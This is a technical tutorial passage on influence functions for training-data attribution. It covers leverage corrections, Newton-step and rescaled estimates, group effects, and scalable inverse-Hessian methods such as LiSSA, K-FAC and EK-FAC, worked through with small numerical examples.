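Suppose a training image has pixel brightnesses (3, 1) and a test image with the same label has (1, 3). The training image is harmful to the test image because $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x$ is about −5.6, even though their inner product of 6 suggests that it helps. Raising the weights of both pixels would change the scores of all the images in which both are bright. Raising the weight of the first pixel and lowering the weight of the second fits the training image better with less effect on those images. The test image depends mostly on the second pixel, so its score falls.

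This also happens with real images. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s and computed the influence of every training image on a test image of a 7. They then repeated the calculation with parts of the formula missing and plotted each version against the full one. When they left out the factor for the training point's own loss, many images that the model already classified with confidence appeared highly influential, even though they should have scored close to zero.

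Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful. This was inevitable because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative and the labels alone determine the sign. With the full formula, many 7s in the training data turn out to be harmful to the test image. Leaving out both parts reduces the formula to a scaled inner product, much like a nearest-neighbour search, and its scores were far from those of the full formula.

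This ablation compares against the complete formula rather than retrained models, so it shows that each part matters but not that the whole is correct. Koh and Liang tested the whole formula separately, and for logistic regression its estimates closely matched retraining. There is some evidence that the Hessian matters in language models too. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small ones with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores could pick out those sentences. Of the three Hessian approximations they compared, the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving the Hessian out, performed worst. Their scores also rescale every gradient to the same length, which removes much of the extra weight of badly fitted points, so the result supports the curvature correction more than the whole formula.

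## Correcting the estimate for full removal, of one point or several

The removal estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, and for the point (1,2) in the four-point regression it gave 90% of the true change. It does much worse for (2,6). Removing that point leaves (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), whose best slope is 1.167, so the true change from the original slope of 1.9 is −0.733. The gradient of the loss on (2,6) is −4.4, so the removal estimate is −4.4/10 = −0.44, or 60% of the true change.

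The point (2,2) has the same input as (2,6), $x = 2$, and its removal estimate is also 60% of the true change, even though it lies closer to the line and on the other side. The distance from the line therefore doesn't explain the shortfall.

### Leverage and the exact deletion formula

Let $A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the curvature of the summed loss in a linear regression, so that $A = nH$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the removed point's loss at $\hat\theta$. All $n$ gradients sum to zero there, so the gradients of the remaining points sum to $-g$. The remaining curvature is $A - xx^\top$, and it is the same everywhere because the loss is quadratic. The new minimum is therefore where $(A - xx^\top)(\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta) - g = 0$, which gives

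$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta = (A - xx^\top)^{-1} g.$$

The removal estimate is $A^{-1}g$, which still includes the removed point's curvature. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after one row of data leaves it:

$$(A - xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1-h}, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1} x.$$

In linear regression $g$ is a multiple of $x$, since $g = -r\,x$, where $r$ is the residual. Multiplying the formula by $x$ gives $A^{-1}x + A^{-1}x \cdot h/(1-h)$, which is $A^{-1}x/(1-h)$. Hence

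$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta = \frac{1}{1-h}\,A^{-1}g.$$

The number $h$ is the point's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is how much the fitted value at the point rises when the point's label rises by one unit. In the four-point regression $A = 10$, so a point with $x = 2$ has a leverage of 4/10, and the correction factor is 1/0.6.

| Point removed | Leverage | Removal estimate | Exact change in slope |
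|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| (1,2) | 0.1 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| (2,2) | 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| (2,6) | 0.4 | −0.440 | −0.733 |

A point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. The removal estimate is proportional to that residual, so it shrinks too. The residual of (2,6) is 2.2 when the point is in the training data and 3.67 when the line is fitted to the other three points. The ratio of the two is 0.6, which is $1-h$ for this point. Dividing the estimate by $1-h$ therefore replaces the residual with the error the model would make on the point if it were trained without it.

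If $A$ has an inverse, the leverages of all the points add up to the number of parameters $p$ (which is 1 here), so the average leverage is $p/n$. In a linear regression with 127 features and 20,000 patients, as in the hospital dataset, the average would be about 0.006, and the correction would hardly matter for a typical patient. A rare feature can still give a few patients high leverage. With 3,289 features and 4,137 emails, as in a spam dataset that appears below, the average would be 0.8, and the correction factor for a point of average leverage would be almost 5.

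As $p$ approaches $n$, the model fits every training point almost exactly. The residuals and the removal estimates both shrink towards zero, even though deleting a point could still change the model a lot. If $p = n$ and the fit is exact, every leverage is 1 and the exact formula becomes 0/0, because the remaining points no longer determine a unique minimum. A penalty on large parameters adds curvature to $A$, which lowers every leverage, so stronger regularisation makes the plain estimate more accurate.

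### When the output bends as well

Correcting the parameters is not always enough, because the estimate for a test loss also treats the loss as linear. At the test point (3,5), the original loss is 0.245 and its gradient is 2.1, so the estimated effect of removing (2,6) is $2.1 \times (-0.44) = -0.924$. This is impossible because the loss cannot fall below zero. The refitted line predicts 3.5, which raises the loss to 1.125, a change of +0.88. The estimate therefore has the wrong sign, and makes (2,6) appear harmful to this test point when it is helpful.

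The test loss is lowest at a slope of 1.667. Lowering the slope from 1.9 to that value improves the prediction, but removing (2,6) lowers it much further, to 1.167. A tangent line drawn at 1.9 keeps falling as the slope decreases, so it misses the rise in loss below 1.667. The next table separates the two approximations.

| Change in slope | Change in test loss, along the tangent | Change in test loss, evaluated at the new slope |
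|---|---|---|
| Removal estimate, −0.44 | −0.924 | −0.053 |
| Exact, −0.733 | −1.540 | +0.880 |

Correcting only the slope makes the estimate worse, and evaluating the loss properly with the wrong slope still gives the wrong sign. Computing the new parameters and running the model on the test point avoids the second approximation. This takes little compute for one removal, but it requires rerunning the model for every training point under consideration, whereas the linear version needs only an inner product for each.

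For nonlinear models, linearisation can matter more than the leverage correction. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed TRAK, an attribution method for large networks. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation and then applies a one-step deletion formula with a $1-h$ denominator. The researchers proved that, for models with fewer parameters than training points, the error from the deletion formula becomes negligible relative to the effect of removing a point as the dataset grows. The error from linearisation can be as large as that effect.

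A simulation with three classes and 200 parameters showed the same pattern. When the test point was also the removed training point, 95% of the true effects were below 0.61. Linearisation raised this threshold to 1.09, and replacing exact deletion with the deletion formula in the linearised model did not change it. The linearisation applied to the model during training as well as to its output on the test point, so the nonlinearity of that output explains only part of the error. The inflated scores still separated strongly influential points from unrelated ones, so they can be used to find the most influential points but not to predict the size of an effect.

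### A Newton step with the point removed

The exact formula relies on a quadratic loss. For other losses, one can still use the curvature of the remaining points, measured at the trained parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{-T} \approx \hat\theta + \Big(\sum_{z_i \notin T} \nabla^2 L(z_i,\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1} \sum_{z_i \in T} \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $T$ is the set of removed points, which may contain just one. This is a Newton step on the loss that retraining would minimise. (The Newton step in Koh and Liang's account of plain influence uses the curvature of the full dataset.) If there is a separate penalty, its curvature belongs in the bracket too.

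In logistic regression, a single Newton step can underestimate the effect of removing a point. Suppose ten training points all have the single feature $x = 1$, eight with the label $+1$ and two with the label $-1$. The fitted parameter is $\log 4 = 1.386$, which gives the label $+1$ a probability of 0.8. Removing one of the negative points raises the parameter to $\log 8$, a change of 0.693. The gradient of the removed point's loss is 0.8 and the total curvature is 1.6, so the plain estimate of the change is 0.5. The Newton step uses the curvature without the removed point, which is 1.44, and gives 0.556. This is still too small because the curvature falls further as the parameter rises and the model becomes more confident. A second Newton step, with the gradients and curvature recomputed, brings the total to 0.686.

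This gap is large because the example has only ten points. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared single Newton steps with actual retraining for groups of up to a quarter of the training data. The Newton steps were close to the results of retraining on most of the datasets, even where plain influence was far off, but their error was larger on the hospital data.

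Proving that the Newton step should be this accurate took longer. Older error bounds assumed that the loss is strongly convex at every parameter value, which is false for logistic regression without a penalty because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. With a penalty, the bounds divide by the cube of the penalty strength, and practical penalties are so weak that the bounds become too large to be useful. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) replaces the strong convexity assumption with a local condition. If the loss on the remaining points has enough curvature near the end of the Newton step, and that curvature changes slowly along the step, there must be a minimum close by. For a convex loss, that minimum is the retrained model.

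They then worked out the errors for logistic regression with random Gaussian features, where $p$ and the number of removed points $k$ are both far below $\sqrt{n}$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the average errors in the parameters when the removed points are chosen at random are

$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kp}{n^2}, \qquad \text{plain influence: } \frac{k^{3/2}p^{1/2} + k^{1/2}p^{3/2}}{n^2} \quad \text{when } k \text{ is well below or well above } p.$$

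For a single point, the Newton step's error is therefore smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{p}$, or 20 for a model with 400 parameters. Removing one point moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{p}/n$ in this setting, so the plain estimate has a relative error of about $p/n$, which is also the average leverage. The Newton step's advantage is less certain when an adversary picks a group of $k$ points to maximize the error. It is still clearly better when $k$ is much smaller than $p$, but for larger groups both errors can grow like $k^2/n^2$.

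The Newton step requires more computation than plain influence because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, whereas plain influence uses the same inverse Hessian for every question about the dataset. The estimated effect of a group is also no longer the sum of its members' scores, so one cannot find the most influential group of 100 by sorting the points by score and taking the top 100.

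### Rescaled influence functions

A compromise is to take the Newton step for each point separately and add the results. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, define the estimate for a group $T$ as

$$\hat\theta_{-T} \approx \hat\theta + \sum_{z_i \in T} A_{-i}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $A_{-i}$ is the summed curvature of every point except $z_i$. In logistic regression and other generalised linear models, each point contributes curvature along a single direction, so the Sherman–Morrison formula applies. The estimate for each point is its plain removal estimate divided by $1 - h_i$. In logistic regression, the leverage becomes

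$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes and $A$ is the summed curvature of the loss, including any penalty. A point that the model classifies with great confidence has little leverage, since $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ is then close to zero. Once the inverse is available, each leverage needs one matrix-vector product, and the extra running time in the experiments was negligible. The correction still requires an inverse Hessian to start with, which is the main difficulty for a large network. For models in which a single point adds curvature in many directions, the leave-one-out inverses can also take much longer to compute.

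The guarantee bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step for the whole group. It doesn't cover the gap to retraining in general, but it does in linear regression, where the Newton step is exact. The bound grows with $k^2$, with roughly one contribution for each pair of removed points, and shrinks when different points have little overlap in their gradients and curvature. For linear regression with random Gaussian inputs, the gap is small relative to the largest effects if $k$ is well below $n/\sqrt{p}$. An earlier bound for plain influence applies only up to about $n/p^2$. With 10,000 points and 100 parameters, these limits are about 1,000 points and one point, ignoring constants and logarithms.

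Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound clips. They trained logistic regressions on fixed features, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, and retrained. The rescaled estimates and the Newton steps mostly matched the effects measured by retraining, while plain influence usually underestimated them. The sound clips were an exception, with visible errors even after rescaling. The paper shows these results in scatter plots and gives no summary statistic for the improvement.

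Two further experiments support the leverage explanation. On film reviews with 512 features, plain and rescaled estimates agreed when there were many more reviews than features, and only the plain estimates became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. On the dog and fish images, strengthening the penalty brought the two estimates close together again. In another test, a mislabelled picture of a car was added to the training data, and both methods were used to estimate how removing it would change the model's raw score for that picture. This score is linear in the parameters, so any difference from retraining comes from the parameter estimate. Plain influence underestimated the change, and rescaling brought the estimate much closer to the retrained result.

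Rubinstein and Hopkins also used nonlinear outputs such as test loss in their main experiments, where it made little difference whether they evaluated the output at the estimated parameters or linearised it. The sign error at (3,5) is therefore an extreme case, produced by removing a quarter of a tiny dataset.

### Why the effects of two points do not add

Removing (2,2) and (2,6) together leaves only (1,1) and (1,2), whose best slope is 1.5. The true change is −0.4. The two plain estimates add up to $0.36 - 0.44 = -0.08$, and even the exact single effects add up to $0.6 - 0.733 = -0.133$, a third of the true change.

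The rest arises because the first removal changes the effect of the second. Removing (2,6) lowers the slope to 1.167. The residual of (2,2) then shrinks from −1.8 to −0.33, and its leverage rises from 0.4 to 0.67 because it is the only point left at $x = 2$. Removing it now raises the slope by 0.333 instead of 0.6, so the total change is $-0.733 + 0.333 = -0.4$.

For a group in a linear regression, a matrix replaces the single leverage. Its diagonal contains the leverages of the removed points, and its other entries are $x_i^\top A^{-1}x_j$, which measure how strongly the label of one removed point affects the fitted value of another. Rescaled influence uses only the diagonal. That works when the removed points barely affect each other's fitted values, but for this pair every entry in the matrix is 0.4. The Newton step uses the whole matrix. It divides the total gradient of −0.8 by the remaining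 curvature of 2, which gives exactly −0.4.

Copies are the clearest case. Koh and colleagues show that, for a group of $k$ identical points in a binary linear classifier, each with leverage $h$, the Newton estimate of the change in a prediction is the plain group estimate multiplied by $1/(1-kh)$. With ten copies of leverage 0.09 each, the factor is about 1.1 for removing one and 10 for removing all ten. Documents that repeat the same fact behave much like copies.

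The problem is simpler for large random groups. Removing a random fifth of the data lowers the curvature by about a fifth in every direction, and the single-point corrections do not account for this. In their paper on the Newton step, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$, which is 1.25 here. Under the same assumptions as before, the result then differs from the Newton step, on average, by no more than the order of the Newton step's own error. Tests on synthetic data and film reviews supported this, and the estimate improved most for large removals. For the pair at $x = 2$, the factor is 2, which improves the estimate from −0.133 to −0.267. This still falls short because the removed points hold 80% of the curvature, whereas a random half of the data would hold about half.

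### How well plain estimates rank groups

Plain influence ignores all of this, so we would expect it to fail for large groups of similar points. To try to make it fail, Koh and colleagues trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, some were random, and others contained points that all had a strong positive or negative influence on the same test loss. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

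The estimates were often far too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the true effects, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.89 and 0.99. Groups from real sources gave similar results. In a language task where each group was the examples written by one crowdworker, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86. Retraining without the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples confirmed the predicted direction of their effect on test performance.

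Koh and colleagues split the error between plain influence and the Newton step into two parts, the same two as in the (3,5) example. One comes from the curvature that leaves with the group, and the other from the curvature of the output. The first part depends on the matrix

$$D = \big(I - A^{-1/2} A_T A^{-1/2}\big)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A_T$ is the curvature that the removed points contributed and $A$ includes any penalty. For the pair at $x = 2$, this is $1/(1-0.8) - 1 = 4$, so the plain estimate of −0.08 is missing four times its own value. With one parameter, $D$ can only stretch the estimate. With several, it stretches some directions more than others, and the corrected change can point to a different prediction altogether. Koh and colleagues constructed groups for which the plain estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs, so the high correlations are a fact about their datasets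 and not a general property of the method.

The second part explains why the plain estimate did not reliably understate the change when removing a group lowered the test loss. A loss that curves upwards falls by less than its tangent predicts and rises by more, so the two errors act in opposite directions when the loss falls and in the same direction when it rises.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest why the plain estimates so often give the right order. If most points in a dataset have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies their scores by about the same number, which changes the sizes of the scores but not their order. They also found an exception in a dataset of 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs with 2,048 features each. There, the relationship between the plain estimate and the true effect differed between kinds of groups, so a group with a larger plain estimate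 could have a smaller true effect. The rescaled estimates remained accurate. Good rankings are therefore most likely when leverages are low or nearly equal, which one can check before relying on the scores.

### Cross terms from the curvature of the output

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the output and leave the parameter estimate alone. Let $f$ be the output of interest, such as the average loss on a test set, and let $H_f$ be its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, so that the plain estimate of the parameter shift from removing $z_i$ is $u_i/n$. Their estimate for a group is

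$$f(\hat\theta_{-T}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in T} u_i^\top H_f\,u_j.$$

The first sum is plain influence. The second has a cross term for every pair of removed points. For a convex output, this term is positive when the two shifts affect the output in similar ways and negative when they affect it in opposite ways. In logistic regression, two points with similar features usually have a positive cross term if their labels agree and a negative one if they differ.

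For the loss at (3,5), the plain estimate of the effect of removing the pair at $x = 2$ is −0.168. The second sum raises it to −0.139, which is close to the true change of −0.12. This closeness is a coincidence, because the estimated shift in the slope is still −0.08 when it should be −0.4. The estimated and true slopes happen to lie at almost the same distance on either side of the slope that fits (3,5) best, so their losses are similar. When only (2,6) is removed, the formula gives −0.053, but the true change is +0.88. If the output is linear in the parameters, as the fitted slope is, then $H_f$ is zero and the method adds nothing. It therefore addresses a different error from the Newton step and rescaling.

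The gains in experiments were nevertheless large. Heo and colleagues used six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. They formed groups of similar points, retrained from scratch without each group, and compared the estimates with the change in average test loss. Their method had the highest rank correlation in all six cases, exceeding that of plain influence by as much as 0.67. A 2020 alternative by Basu and colleagues expands the parameter shift, rather than the output, to second order. It was unstable in these tests, and adding it to the new method either made little difference or worsened the results. The baselines did not include the Newton step or rescaled influence, so the experiment does not show which correction matters more for similar groups.

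The same formula can guide the choice of data to add. Adding points reverses the sign of the first sum but not the second, so the formula penalizes a candidate that resembles examples already chosen. Heo and colleagues used the formula to pick 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, separately for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the best plain influence scores. The method scored highest on five of the tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 52.7, while choosing examples similar to the task scored 58.4.

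Plain influence did worse than random selection because its highest-scoring examples tended to be similar to each other. On handwritten digits, small selections by plain influence came from only a few of the ten classes, while the new method covered the classes about as evenly as random selection. These results show that the cross terms help to avoid redundant data. They are weaker evidence that the predicted effects are accurate, because selection only requires ranking useful examples above useless ones.

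## Computing the estimate for a large model

Every version of the removal estimate so far contains an inverse Hessian, which only requires dividing by a number when the model has one parameter. With $p$ parameters, each of the $n$ training points contributes to all $p^2$ entries of the Hessian, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang therefore estimate the total to be on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations.

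The logistic regression on MNIST in "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" has $p = 7{,}840$ parameters and $n = 55{,}000$ training points. Its Hessian has about 61.5 million entries, which fit into 250 megabytes at four bytes each. Forming and inverting it takes roughly four trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can manage. The Hessian of a model with one billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill four exabytes. Inverting it would take about $10^{27}$ operations, or some 32,000 years at a quadrillion operations per second.

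The influence formula uses only the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient, and some methods compute that product without constructing the Hessian.

### One solve for each test point

The standard procedure has three steps. Compute the gradient of the loss at the test point, solve a linear system to multiply it by the inverse Hessian, and take the dot product of the result with each training gradient:

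$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta), \qquad \text{removal estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\, s_{\text{test}}^\top \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This grouping works because the Hessian is symmetric. It requires the difficult step, the solve, only once per test point instead of once per training point. In the earlier two-pixel example, the test image has brightnesses (1, 3), and multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives (−3.89, 6.11). The dot product with the training image (3, 1) is −5.6, as before. Another training image with the same label, (1, 2), needs only one more dot product, which gives 8.3. An analyst who wants the effect of one training point on many test points can instead multiply the inverse Hessian by the training point's gradient once and reuse the result.

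To solve the system, one needs a way to multiply the Hessian by any given vector $v$. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla R(\hat\theta + r v)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

Subtracting the gradients at two nearby parameter values gives an approximation to the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$. In 1994 Barak Pearlmutter described an exact method that takes about as long as computing a gradient, on the order of $p$ operations per training point. Deep learning software can do it by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $v$, and differentiating the result.

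In logistic regression, for example, a point's Hessian can be multiplied by $v$ without forming the matrix. The Hessian is $w\,xx^\top$, where $w$ is the product of the two class probabilities, so its product with $v$ is $w\,(x^\top v)\,x$. For an image with 784 pixels, this takes one dot product and one rescaling of $x$, whereas the matrix has more than 600,000 entries.

### Conjugate gradients

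Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems, uses these products to compute $H^{-1}v$ by minimisation. This vector minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$ over $t$, because the function's gradient, $Ht - v$, is zero there. Each iteration computes one Hessian-vector product and moves in a new direction, chosen so that the step doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic the method finishes after at most $p$ iterations, but in practice far fewer often give a good approximation.

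Stopping too early can give a score with the wrong sign. In the two-pixel example, the first iteration gives (0.68, 2.03), and the score of the training image (3, 1) is 4.1, which makes the image look helpful. The second iteration gives the exact score, −5.6. The curvature is 1.8 when both pixel weights rise together and 0.2 when one rises and the other falls. The first iteration makes little progress in the flatter direction, and that direction determines the sign of the score.

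Each iteration also uses the Hessian of the full empirical risk, which requires a pass over all $n$ training points. With a large dataset, even a few dozen iterations per test point take a long time.

### A recursion that samples one point at a time

Koh and Liang found a stochastic method significantly faster. They adapted it from an optimisation algorithm by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, now usually known as LiSSA. It rests on a series for the inverse. For any number $h$ between 0 and 2, $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, and the same holds for a matrix whose curvature in every direction lies in that range. One can add up the series with a recursion that starts from $s_0 = v$ and repeats $s_j = v + (I - H)s_{j-1}$. LiSSA replaces the full Hessian with that of a single training point $z_j$, drawn at random for each step:

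$$s_j = v + s_{j-1} - \nabla^2 L(z_j,\hat\theta)\,s_{j-1}.$$

The random draws give the right answer on average but add noise, so Koh and Liang ran the recursion several times and averaged the results. For the MNIST regression, they used 10 runs of 5,000 steps each. The estimates were accurate and took 50,000 single-point products, fewer than the 55,000 in one iteration of conjugate gradients. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential points.

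LiSSA's recursion diverges if the curvature in some direction is above 2, because each term of the series is then larger than the last. The method uses one point's Hessian at a time, so Koh and Liang assume that no single point has a curvature above 1. If one does, multiplying the loss by a small constant fixes the problem without moving the minimum. For logistic regression, a point's curvature is at most $\|x\|^2/4$, so the constant is easy to choose. For a neural network there is usually no such bound, and one has to try different constants until the recursion converges.

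A smaller scaling constant slows convergence in flat directions. After $t$ steps of the averaged recursion, the estimate in a direction with curvature $h$ has reached a fraction $1-(1-h)^{t+1}$ of its final value. With 5,000 steps, this is over 99% for a curvature of 0.001 but only 39% for 0.0001. In the hospital dataset, the curvature along the child indicator was at most 0.00005 without a penalty, so 5,000 steps would recover only about a fifth of the inverse in that direction. Stopping too soon would therefore understate the influence of points with rare features. The MNIST regression had a penalty of 0.01, which prevents the curvature from falling this low unless the scaling constant is very small.

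Negative curvature also makes the recursion diverge, because $1-h$ is then greater than 1. Such curvature is common in neural networks that have not reached a minimum. Koh and Liang suggest sampling a small batch of points at each step to make the recursion more stable, but this only reduces the noise and doesn't remove negative curvature in the empirical risk itself.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that iterative solvers often need thousands of steps to perform decently. They also describe ASTRA, a 2025 method that shortens the process by first evening out the curvature with one of the structured approximations below.

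### How much damping to add

Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which raises the curvature in every direction by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds the size of the most negative curvature, the matrix becomes positive definite and the solvers above can be used. Koh and Liang added $\lambda = 0.01$ for a convolutional network that had not converged. More damping also reduces the number of steps LiSSA needs, because it raises the smallest curvature.

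The drawback is that damping shrinks the contribution of flat directions. In the two-pixel example, the score of the training image (3, 1) is

$$\frac{8}{1.8+\lambda} - \frac{2}{0.2+\lambda}.$$

The estimate is −5.6 without damping, −2.5 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and +0.6 with $\lambda = 0.5$, which makes the harmful image appear helpful. With very heavy damping, the Hessian hardly matters, and the estimate ranks training points by the plain dot product between gradients. A damped estimate also measures something somewhat different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

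A fixed damping value $\lambda$, such as 0.01, can be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another, because the layers' curvatures differ in scale. A common rule sets $\lambda$ separately for each layer at 0.1 times the average eigenvalue of its curvature matrix (the eigenvalues are the curvatures along the matrix's principal directions). This takes little computation, because the average eigenvalue is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries divided by their number. *LoRIF* follows this rule for its main baseline, but its public code sets the multiplier to 0.5 for its own method because this was more stable. No theory determines the multiplier, so it makes sense to check whether the top-ranked training points stay the same when the damping changes.

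### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Another way to deal with negative curvature is to leave out the part of the Hessian that causes it. Let $u_i$ be the model's outputs for training point $i$, and let $J_i$ contain their derivatives with respect to the parameters. Let $B_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, and $g_{ik}$ the slope of the loss in output $k$. The chain rule gives

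$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top B_i J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k g_{ik}\,\nabla^2 u_{ik}.$$

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so this matrix has no negative curvature. It can still have zero curvature in some directions, so it usually needs damping too.

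Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product $ab$. The only label is 2, the loss is half the squared error, and both weights are 0.5. The Hessian then has curvatures of 1.75 and −1.25, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix has 0.5 and 0. Once $ab = 2$, the slope $g$ is zero, so the second sum vanishes and the two matrices are equal. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore introduces little error for a network that fits its training data well, but it can introduce a large error early in training. The two matrices are also equal at any parameter values if the outputs are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression.

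Language model methods often simplify further by replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix with the average outer product of each example's loss gradient with itself. In logistic regression, this replaces the product of the two class probabilities in each point's curvature with the square of the probability given to the wrong label. With probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047, the product is 0.045, while the square is 0.002 if the more probable label is correct and 0.907 if it is wrong. If the labels occur with those probabilities, the square averages 0.045, the same as the product. The approximation is therefore good when the model's probabilities match the data, and poor when the model is overconfident or has memorised its training labels.

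### A smoothed loss where derivatives are missing

A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is the label times the model's score. The loss is flat above $s=1$ and has a constant slope below it. Koh and Liang trained one to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, set the missing derivatives at the corner ($s=1$) to zero, and computed influence as usual. The estimates were far too large. All the curvature came from the penalty, so the calculation did not account for how close each training point was to the corner, where a small change in the model can change the slope of the loss on that point.

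They then kept the trained weights but computed influence with a smooth curve in place of the hinge:

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s,t) = t\,\log\!\big(1+\exp\big((1-s)/t\big)\big).$$

As $t$ shrinks, this loss approaches the hinge loss. Its second derivative is highest at the corner, where it equals $1/(4t)$. With $t=0.001$, the peak is 250, but at a distance of 0.01 from the corner the second derivative is below 0.05. With $t=0.1$, the peak is lower and the curvature spreads over a much wider range.

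Koh and Liang took one misclassified test image and the 100 training images with the most influence on it, retrained the original support vector machine without each one, and compared the actual changes in loss with the estimates. The correlation was 0.95 at $t=0.001$ and 0.91 at $t=0.1$. The smoothing therefore doesn't need precise tuning, at least for this model, and the model can keep its original loss. Koh and Liang suggest treating other non-differentiable components the same way, but this experiment covers only a convex model whose loss has one kind of corner.

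### Kronecker factors for language models

In a language model, even a single layer's curvature matrix is too large to be practical. GPT-2 small, for example, has layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Each of these layers has 2.4 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, makes this manageable. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and ignores all interactions between layers. Within a layer, it uses the fact that the gradient of the weights for one token is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $s$ at its outputs. If $a$ and $s$ were independent, the layer's curvature matrix would be built entirely from two small matrices:

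$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Inverting the product requires only the inverses of $A$ and $S$. If the test gradient for the layer is a matrix $V$ with a row for each output and a column for each input, multiplying it by the inverse gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For the GPT-2 layer, the two factors have about 10 million entries in total, so they take up 40 megabytes instead of 22 terabytes.

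The independence assumption does not hold in general. Consider a layer with one weight, where half of the examples have $a^2 = s^2 = 2$ and the other half have $a = s = 0$. The averages of $a^2$ and $s^2$ are both 1, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 1, but the true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 2. If $a$ were nonzero only when $s$ was zero, with the same averages, K-FAC would still give 1, but the true value would be 0.

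Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, fixes errors of this kind. It keeps the principal directions of $A \otimes S$ but measures the average squared gradient along each one, instead of multiplying the eigenvalues of the two factors. This gives the exact answer in the one-weight example. In a real layer, the directions may be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't change them.

Thomas George and colleagues developed EK-FAC in 2018, again for training. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used it to compute influence functions for language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. With EK-FAC, inverting the curvature was no longer the main obstacle, but they still had to compute the gradient of every training text for each new batch of queries (the prompts or outputs under study). To reduce this computation, they compressed the query gradients so that more queries could share one pass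 over the training texts, and they searched only a small part of the training data.

### Storing compressed gradients

If one expects many queries, it makes sense to compute the training gradients once and store them, but they take up a lot of space. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a model with 8 billion parameters and C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages. Storing the full gradient for every passage at four bytes per number would take about 12 exabytes.

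The TrackStar method shrinks each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. Each number is the dot product of the gradient with a random direction. The dot product of two projected gradients equals that of the originals on average, up to a scaling factor, and the error shrinks as the number of directions grows. A random matrix for the whole model would be enormous, so TrackStar multiplies each block of the gradient by a small random matrix on each side. The projected gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

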